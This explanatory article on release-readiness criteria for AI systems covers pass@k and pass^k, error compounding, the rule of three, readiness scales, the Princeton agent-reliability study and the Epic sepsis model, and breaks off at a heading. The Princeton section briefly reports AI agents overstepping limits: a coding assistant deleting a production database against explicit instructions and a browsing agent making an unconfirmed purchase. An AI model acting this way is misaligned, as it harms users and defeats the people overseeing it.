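# Criteria for deciding whether an AI system is ready for release or sale

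## Success in a test and reliability in use

Before an organisation releases or sells an AI system, someone has to decide whether the system works well enough. The evidence comes mostly from tests, such as a set of exam questions, a file of past patient records or a simulated customer-service desk. But the decision is about what will happen afterwards, when people who had no part in the tests use the system for their own purposes. Makers of medical software, operators of driverless taxis and developers of chatbots all have to make this decision, and they have set very different standards.

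It helps to keep two standards apart. Under the research standard, a system counts as successful if it achieves a stated result under conditions the experimenters specify. Under the commercial standard, a system counts as ready if it performs as promised for customers, at an acceptable rate and severity of failure. (Placing a product on the market also has a legal meaning, which is a separate matter.)

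The research standard is the right one for finding out whether something can be done. If a program proves an open theorem once, then programs can prove it, even if the first forty attempts failed. Researchers also have good reason to use narrow tasks and clean data, since otherwise they could not tell what caused an improvement. But these results don't help a shop decide whether it can depend on software to issue refunds. For that, the shop has to know how often the software will refund the wrong order and what those mistakes will cost to fix.

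Developers often apply both standards to one system at different times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a guide for engineers who build agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls other software. The guide recommends capability tests with a low initial pass rate, because they are meant to find out what an agent can do. Regression tests check that a new version hasn't broken something that used to work, and an agent should pass nearly all of them. Once an agent masters a capability test, the team can move that test into the regression suite, where it measures whether the agent still does the task reliably rather than whether it can do it at all.

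Reliability has an exact meaning in engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition of it as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *ISO 25010*, a standard for software quality, has much the same wording. A claim that a system is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the system is reliable at, for how long, and in what circumstances.

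Success in a test and reliability in use both depend on conditions. Experimenters choose the conditions of a test, but a product's operating conditions, the users, inputs, places and circumstances it has to work with, come largely from its customers. A seller can narrow these conditions by supporting only one language or city, but customers will still phrase requests badly, upload the wrong file and change their minds halfway. NIST uses a separate term, robustness, for how well a system maintains its performance across varied circumstances, including uses nobody planned for.

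The standards also differ in which results count. A research claim can rest on the best or the average of many attempts, but a customer gets whatever result the system produces. A company with a million customers will deliver its worst results to some of them.

### At least once, or every time

Evaluators have a pair of measures for this difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, so that one outcome does not change the odds of the next, then

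pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. Its chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5) is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

*τ-bench* (2024), which proposed pass^k, links pass@k to discovering solutions and pass^k to work that needs consistency, such as customer service. Pass@k suits writing code against automatic tests, because the tests identify the attempt that worked and the failed ones use only computing time. A customer-service agent usually has no such filter, and five attempts at a refund may result in five refunds. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of industrial maintenance tasks, uses pass^k on similar grounds, because operators there cannot practically keep retrying until something works.

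Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate these quantities from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With 18 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 is 8,568/15,504, or 55%. Raising 18/20 to the fifth power instead gives 59%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average. Both methods require many runs, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often report only pass@1 from a single run.

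The formula p^k gives the chance of succeeding in all k runs of a single task, but it can be far off when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran language models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A run counted as a success only if the company's records ended up in the right state with no stray changes. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, succeeded in 66.50% of runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.53% of them and was much less reliable on the rest.

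The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of runs. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% in all 20 runs. Opus 5's average success rate was 15 points higher, and it solved more than four times as many tasks in every run. An agent like Opus 5 would be of some use to a buyer who could tell in advance which half of the tasks it handles reliably. The simulated users were cooperative, so a real help desk might well see worse results. More broadly, researchers at Princeton University report only small gains in agents' reliability over two years in which accuracy climbed steadily.

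### Errors that add up over a long task

The same multiplication applies within a single task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and the task fails if any step fails. The task then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). With 69 steps, it succeeds slightly less than half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a general model. He assumed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need for the task. As with radioactive decay, this gives the agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 90% success, tasks can be only about a seventh as long, and for 99%, about a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the length by about ten again.

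Real agents can do better or worse than this baseline. An agent will succeed more often than the product of its step success rates if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and less often if later steps are harder than earlier ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a shortfall for one model, which succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks when its short-task results and an assumption of independence predicted 33.0%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is higher than the 34% the same calculation gives. Averaging over unequal models accounts for some of that difference, though probably not all of it.

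*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of failure during a task. The drop may show only that agents rarely recover from errors. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and the steps after it lower the later average.

Ord has since withdrawn the claim of a constant rate and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that inference too. The underlying data show success rates across many different tasks of varying length. Successes on very long tasks come mostly from tasks that are easy for their length, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks could help settle this. Zhao's own analysis of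 such runs leans towards a rising risk for some models, but it relies on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

Poor recovery from mistakes seems to be a large part of the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

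### What a clean test record proves

A system can pass every trial and still have a failure rate that matters. Suppose it gets through n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate q that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if a system completes n trials without a failure and n is large, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly q = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Over a million uses, a rate of 1% means 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure.

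The true rate may be far below the bound, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the eventual uses, so the bound is unreliable if the tester picked easy cases.

Software engineers state reliability requirements in terms that fit this kind of evidence. Notes from CCSU (Central Connecticut State University) on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* recommend using the probability of failure on demand for a system that people use only occasionally, and the failure rate for a system that handles a stream of similar requests.

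### How much failure a user can afford

Some failures are a nuisance and others are ruinous, so no single success rate can serve as the bar for every product. The costs give a starting point. Let a success be worth B and let a failure cost C. With success rate p, the average use gains

pB − (1 − p)C

An AI system saves time on average only if its success rate p is greater than C/(B + C), where B is the time a success saves and C is the time needed to fix a failure. Suppose a success saves 5 minutes and a failure takes 120 minutes to fix. The success rate must then be above 120/125, or 96%. At 90%, a hundred uses would save 450 minutes and lose 1,200.

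A system can be useful at a lower success rate if its failures waste less time. Suppose each success saves the user 5 minutes, before subtracting the 2 minutes spent checking every result. If checking catches every failure, so that each one loses the user only 10 more minutes, the system saves time overall when its success rate is above (10 + 2)/(5 + 10), or 80%. A developer who cannot raise the success rate may still get a usable product by making mistakes easy to see and undo. The gain disappears if checking takes as long as the work it replaces.

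*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable in a military system depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only gives recommendations. NIST likewise leaves precise thresholds to human judgment and says measurements of reliability should take account of the greater harm that some failures cause.

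Severe or irreversible failures need a separate limit, because averaging hides them. A million uses that save five minutes each add up to about 83,000 hours, and in a simple sum of costs and benefits that total could outweigh somebody's death. The people who save the time are often not the people at risk. The threshold C/(B + C) is also useful only if p can be estimated accurately. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, which is more than almost any test budget allows.

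Organisations can handle this with acceptance criteria, which are conditions a candidate version must meet before they approve its release. If a version fails a blocking criterion, it is not released, however good its other results are, including its average performance. Even a version that meets every criterion carries some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

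### When use differs from the test

The calculations so far assume that the test resembles the use. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it encounters in use. Browne and Bailey give the example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. They also imagine a vision system trained mostly on desert scenes, which may struggle in a jungle. Three hundred trials without a failure in clear weather put a bound on the failure rate only for those conditions.

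Developers can look for such gaps before release through validation, which tests whether a system meets the needs of its intended use. External validation does this on data or at sites that played no part in building the system, preferably with testers who did not build it either, but it still leaves out conditions that nobody thought of.

A staged rollout can catch some faults that testing misses. The developer releases the system to progressively larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 300 trials will miss it 97% of the time, whereas a first stage with 50,000 uses should reveal it about five times. Roughly five users will then experience the fault, which is acceptable for a garbled calendar entry but much less acceptable for a car crash. Engineers can avoid some of this exposure with a shadow deployment, in which the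 new system runs on live data but isn't allowed to act.

Rolling back a release, or replacing it with an earlier version, shortens the time a bad version stays in use but does not undo the consequences so far. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem within a single run. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has already made, and the restored agent may send the payment again. By their count, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

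### Technology readiness levels

Engineers had a formal scale for tracking technology from research to use long before current AI. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels. NASA expanded it to nine in the 1990s, and industry widely adopted it. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes software at each level and the evidence needed to complete that level, as outlined below.

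| Level | State of the software | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles and mathematical formulation | Peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | A speculative application, with experiments on synthetic data | Written concept covering feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Limited functions, with components still separate | Results that validate predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Key components working together in a laboratory | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
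| 5 | End-to-end system in a relevant environment | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of scaling requirements |
| 6 | Prototype on full-scale, realistic problems | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Prototype with all key functions in the operational environment | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Finished, debugged and documented system | Tests that verify predictions |
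| 9 | System in successful operation | Documented results from real missions |

On NASA's technology readiness scale, a published paper is enough to complete level 1, and a strong research result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) would be at about level 3 or 4. The standard for a commercial product belongs near the top. NASA treats a major improvement to a level 9 technology as a new idea at level 1, while the original design stays at level 9. Applied literally, this rule would return every substantial update of an AI model to level 1, which is hard to reconcile with products that change every few months.

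Browne and Bailey argue that the scale does not account for what is peculiar to AI. A system can reach level 7, with a working prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five gates, each with a minimum standard: alignment with the commanders' intentions, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and the readiness of the human operators. The gates are hard to apply, and Browne and Bailey concede that judging alignment is partly a question of values and that alignment arguably can never be completely assured.

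*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges three earlier adaptations into a new nine-level scale. A system's level depends on where the evidence comes from. Pilots, beta programmes and shadow deployments correspond to level 7, and a complete, qualified system to level 8. Known weaknesses then cap the level, much like a blocking criterion. If the legality of the data is in doubt, for example, good experiments cannot raise the system above the cap. Level 9 requires monitoring for changes in the data and in performance, so a launched product without it stays at level 8.

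Their scale also ties readiness to the breadth of the claim. If developers claim a broad use but have evidence only from a narrow field, the system gets only the level that this evidence supports for the broad use. This matters for general-purpose assistants, whose developers claim a very wide range of uses. A clear weakness is that the scale rates written descriptions and treats silence about a possible problem as neutral, so a developer who leaves out a data problem avoids the cap. Vasquez and colleagues tried the scale on graduate theses, which are very different from commercial release decisions.

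A more important gap for buyers is that NASA's scale requires performance to match predictions but sets no fixed failure rate at any level. A team could predict 90% success, confirm it in operation and reach level 9 with an agent that fails one time in ten. That agent would be a bad purchase for a user who saves 5 minutes on each success and loses 120 on each failure.

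## The Princeton study of AI agents: accuracy compared with reliability

Most published scores for AI agents give the share of tasks an agent completed, often in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability, which such scores leave out. The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

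The Princeton researchers had three incidents in mind. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase its user had not confirmed. A New York City chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. The researchers argue that their metrics could have exposed each weakness before release. They made this argument in hindsight by matching the incidents to metrics on paper, and did not test the three products.

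### How the tests worked

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 validation tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a grader compares the agent's short answer with the correct one. People typically get more than 90% right. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline's agent to change bookings or issue refunds, and a run succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24.

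Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, and the researchers attributed this to causes such as small numerical differences in how busy servers process the same request.

The researchers then changed the conditions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of meeting a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. Further runs changed the data format, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for broken rules and rate how serious each breach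 was.

### Four dimensions, twelve metrics

The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries approach reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
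| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions, each relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Safety here covers only the damage an agent does while attempting a legitimate task, not deliberate attacks or the broader question of an agent's values.

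Outcome consistency shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and both have an accuracy of 60%. One solves the same six tasks in every run and never solves the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A business could give the first agent only the six kinds of work it handles. With the second, there is no safe subset to pick.

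An agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The scores are also based on only five runs per task. With so few runs, an agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would split four to one or five to nothing by luck. If anything, the study's consistency scores are slightly too high.

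The Brier score measures predictability. With confidence c, and an outcome y of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

1 − average of (c − y)²

Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time can score differently. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = 0.79. An agent that reports 95% confidence when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.09) = 0.97.

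The first agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its success rate. The second is less well calibrated but much more useful, because its confidence separates good results from bad ones, an ability called discrimination. A company could accept the 95% answers and send the 30% answers to an employee.

The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

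### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that steady behaviour is easier in a customer-service system, with its fixed tools and rules, than on the open web. They say the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure may also have contributed.

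Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation used for an identical task varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The proposed explanation is that larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from the quirk described above, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time looks consistent.

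Agents handled technical failures better than rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Most models performed well despite tool faults and changed formats, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when a question was phrased differently. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled rewording too.

The fault test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an agent would face a lasting failure on only about 2% of its calls. The rewording test was also lenient in places. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings asks for the population of Paris. That rewording answers part of the original question, so agents could be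 more sensitive to phrasing than the scores suggest.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, though, every agent was severely overconfident, and most agents' confidence scores were no better than chance at identifying successful runs. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The other models' confidence scores would not help an airline decide which refunds to check.

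Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and the most capable model from each company complied best. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. Severe violations were rare.

Work on other kinds of AI also suggests that these properties improve separately. A Stanford team tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five reliability metrics, and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the project, reports that most changes to training improved only one metric. The exception was models that had first learned from a large general collection of images, which did better across the metrics but were slightly less accurate on familiar data. A developer therefore has to measure each property to know whether all of them have improved.

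### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a serious one, so an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score, this agent would score only 0.0025 lower overall than an agent that never broke a rule, and a small improvement in consistency would more than make up the difference.

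Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate for this reason and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, in effect a blocking criterion. But the safety score has the same fault to a lesser degree. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer needs to see frequency and severity separately, and preferably the violations themselves.

The tests are also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if all 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) were free of severe violations, the rule of three would show only that the rate of such violations is below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are weaker evidence than runs of 130 different tasks. For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours.

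### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on a known set of tasks, its developers can fix those tasks or block them, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. The researchers accept this for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect.

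The formula for outcome consistency partly supports each side. An agent with average accuracy a cannot have a consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A capable enough agent must therefore be consistent, but one with 90% accuracy could still score anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Accuracy on the original wording of a task also doesn't guarantee accuracy on other wordings.

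Rabanser and colleagues add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will probably remain well short of perfect. This point is less relevant to a buyer, because a job such as handling an airline's refund requests does not get harder when new benchmarks appear. On a fixed job, an agent might one day be so accurate that measuring its consistency separately adds little. Business agents do not seem to be that accurate yet. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any in the Princeton study, it succeeded in all 20 runs on fewer than half of the simulated business tasks.

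Another objection is that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, for instance in a brainstorming tool. The researchers agree, and suggest that users leave out or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose.

### How far the results carry

The study's two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark, the study used only one scaffold, the software that lets a model call tools and see the results. A different scaffold could produce different reliability results, and the researchers plan to test commercial ones such as Claude Code. Turning off randomness may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

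The safety results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed, and the researchers leave human checks of the safety metrics to future work. The finding that violations have fallen is therefore less certain than the finding on outcome consistency, which requires only a count of successes and failures.

With 26 airline tasks, a single task is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. On the 24 faulty tasks, an agent that did the right thing could be marked wrong, and other benchmarks may have the same problem. The researchers found that accuracy, calibration and safety scores were mostly better on the clean tasks than on the full set. Faulty tasks can distort calibration because a rightly confident agent appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve on the clean tasks, so the faulty tasks don't explain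 why it was low.

### The same agent at 50% and 80% success

Developers and journalists often describe progress in AI agents by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known source of such figures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model METR evaluated in 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%.

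Both figures come from one curve, which can also be used to estimate horizons for stricter requirements. METR's standard method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Shortening the task from 16 hours to 3 hours, a factor of 5.3, raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. The horizons below assume that the same relationship continues. The last three are extrapolations, not METR's own figures.

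| Required success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 96% | about 20 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The drop is steeper than in Ord's model of constant risk, which would put the 80% horizon at about 5 hours. The figures in the lower rows are rough because a few flawed tasks in the test set could change them a lot. The 16-hour figure is also a minimum.

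A buyer who sees only the first row might give the agent two working days of programming at a time. That could make sense for a team with automatic tests that reject bad code, because a failed attempt would waste little more than computing time. A user whose failures are serious enough to require 96% success should consider only tasks of about 20 minutes or less. The horizon also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails one run in five on every task from one that fails every run on a fifth of the tasks, but outcome consistency does.

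The figures are imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This hardly changed the rate at which horizons double. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 3-hour horizon could then be anything from about 1.3 to 7 hours, a range that matters more to a buyer than to someone studying the trend.

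Equal multiples of time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks of 2 minutes, but difficulty climbed after that. The short horizons in the table above fall partly in this 2-to-30-minute range, which is another reason to distrust them.

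METR has also been running out of hard tasks, and acknowledged in January that its current set contained relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly where software can check the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. They did worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

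Work inside companies may differ from the tests even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The data do not prove that the agents improved slowly, because employees may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. Still, a buyer's tasks will probably be closer to OpenAI's messy internal work than to an automatically graded benchmark.

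### Turning measurements into a release decision

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage, but they don't propose any numbers.

*CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon might make such a decision about an agent that answers advertisers' questions by writing and running code. Amazon tested the agent before a planned rollout. Failed executions and wrong answers block the release. If the agent forgets earlier instructions or repeats its searches too often, the team refines it further before wider use. When repeated runs disagree strongly, an expert may review the output.

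In the team's results, the first stage of training raised the agent's overall quality score by 2.6 percentage points over a baseline but lowered its consistency by 1.4 points. After the second stage, both were above the baseline, quality by 9.6 points and consistency by 4.1. The team published only differences from the baseline, for confidentiality. It did not say how many wrong answers would block the release, though the number presumably cannot be zero.

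A more formal proposal comes from Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*. He scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), evidence of compliance with the rules that apply to it (C), and the organisation's control over it (G). With equal weights, the readiness score is the geometric mean

(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

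A weak component lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but an agent with one very low score can still pass. Three scores of 100 and a compliance score of 20 would give 67, which is above the 65 needed to count as "ready with caveats", though below the 85 needed for "ready". To prevent that, Bousetouane adds hard blocks, which cap the score at 64 for conditions including a prohibited use, a critical safety failure and missing mandatory evidence.

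Very little evidence supports the two thresholds. Bousetouane calls them "default experimental policy values" and tested the score on 12 configurations, which combined three language models, two industries, and either weak or thorough instructions and controls. He computed each configuration's score from 25 turns of conversation, then tested the configuration on 10 new turns. Ten turns without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, so passing is weak evidence that a configuration is reliable.

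All three configurations that scored above 85 passed the exam, but the result would have been the same with a threshold of 81 or 90. Two of the three rated "ready with caveats" failed, so a company that released every configuration scoring 65 or more would have released six, including two that failed.

Bousetouane reports that the readiness score ranked passing configurations above failing ones in 98% of pairs, counting a tie as half, compared with 80% for the behaviour score alone. His results table contradicts the 80% figure. No failing configuration had a behaviour score above 52.04 and no passing one had a score below 96, so the behaviour score alone ranked every pair correctly. The hard blocks made no difference either, because every blocked configuration already had a score below 57.

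The experiment has not shown that hard blocks or checks on governance improve the prediction. They may still be useful for things a 10-turn exam cannot test, such as whether anyone in the company is able to shut the agent down. The exam also used the same testing software and the same kind of AI judge as the score, and Bousetouane works for the company behind that software. A convincing validation would compare many more agents' scores before release with their failures in actual use.

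In a larger trial of the same configurations, the mid-sized model made a mistake in 49.79% of turns designed to trip it up when its instructions and controls were weak, and in 0.54% when they were thorough. A release decision should therefore cover the setup as well as the model, because a company that tests a model in one setup and sells it in another learns very little about its product.

### When a person checks the work

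How reliable an agent needs to be depends heavily on whether its output is checked before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They point to coding assistants, which became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers usually look at the code before using it.

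If an agent succeeds with probability p and a reviewer catches a share d of its failures, the share of all results that are wrong and get through is

(1 − p)(1 − d)

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 95% of its failures, 0.5% of all results are wrong and go unnoticed. An agent working alone would have to succeed 99.5% of the time to do as well. But if the reviewer catches only half of the failures, 5% of all results are wrong and go unnoticed, ten times as many. A seller who relies on review to justify a lower success rate should therefore measure what share of failures the reviewers catch.

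Reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than expected, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and fluent text can make a wrong answer look right. Reviewers probably also pay less attention as mistakes become rarer, which would reduce the benefit of a better agent. Review also has to happen before the agent acts, because approving its final report offers no protection if it has already deleted a database.

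Checking everything is expensive, so a company may prefer to check only the doubtful cases. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 100 of them wrong, and employees review the 200 in which it was least confident. With good discrimination, those 200 might include 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20 to reach customers. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the employees will find about 20 mistakes and miss 80. Most of the models on τ-bench were close to the second case. Until discrimination improves, a company would probably do better to review the largest refunds.

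## The Epic sepsis model: sold to hospitals on internal validation

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors sometimes recognise sepsis late because its first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes. A reliable alarm could give them a few extra hours to treat patients.

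Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, offers hospitals a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. About every 15 minutes, the model uses data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each piece of data by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, so chance patterns in the training data have less influence.

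### How hospitals came to use it

Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 across its own documentation and joint results with researchers at other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

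The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures how well a score separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients who set off a false alarm, at every possible threshold. A hospital can't work out from the AUROC alone how many alerts its nurses will have to answer.

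Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It came with Epic's records software, so hospitals already using that software did not need a separate product. The first independent validation, according to its authors, appeared in June 2021. Until then, most hospitals had little evidence of how well the model worked except figures from Epic and its partners.

Internal validation, in which a developer tests its own product, is necessary and can find many faults. But the developer decides what counts as sepsis, whose records to use and which scores to include, and all of these choices affected the results for Epic's model.

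### The Michigan validation

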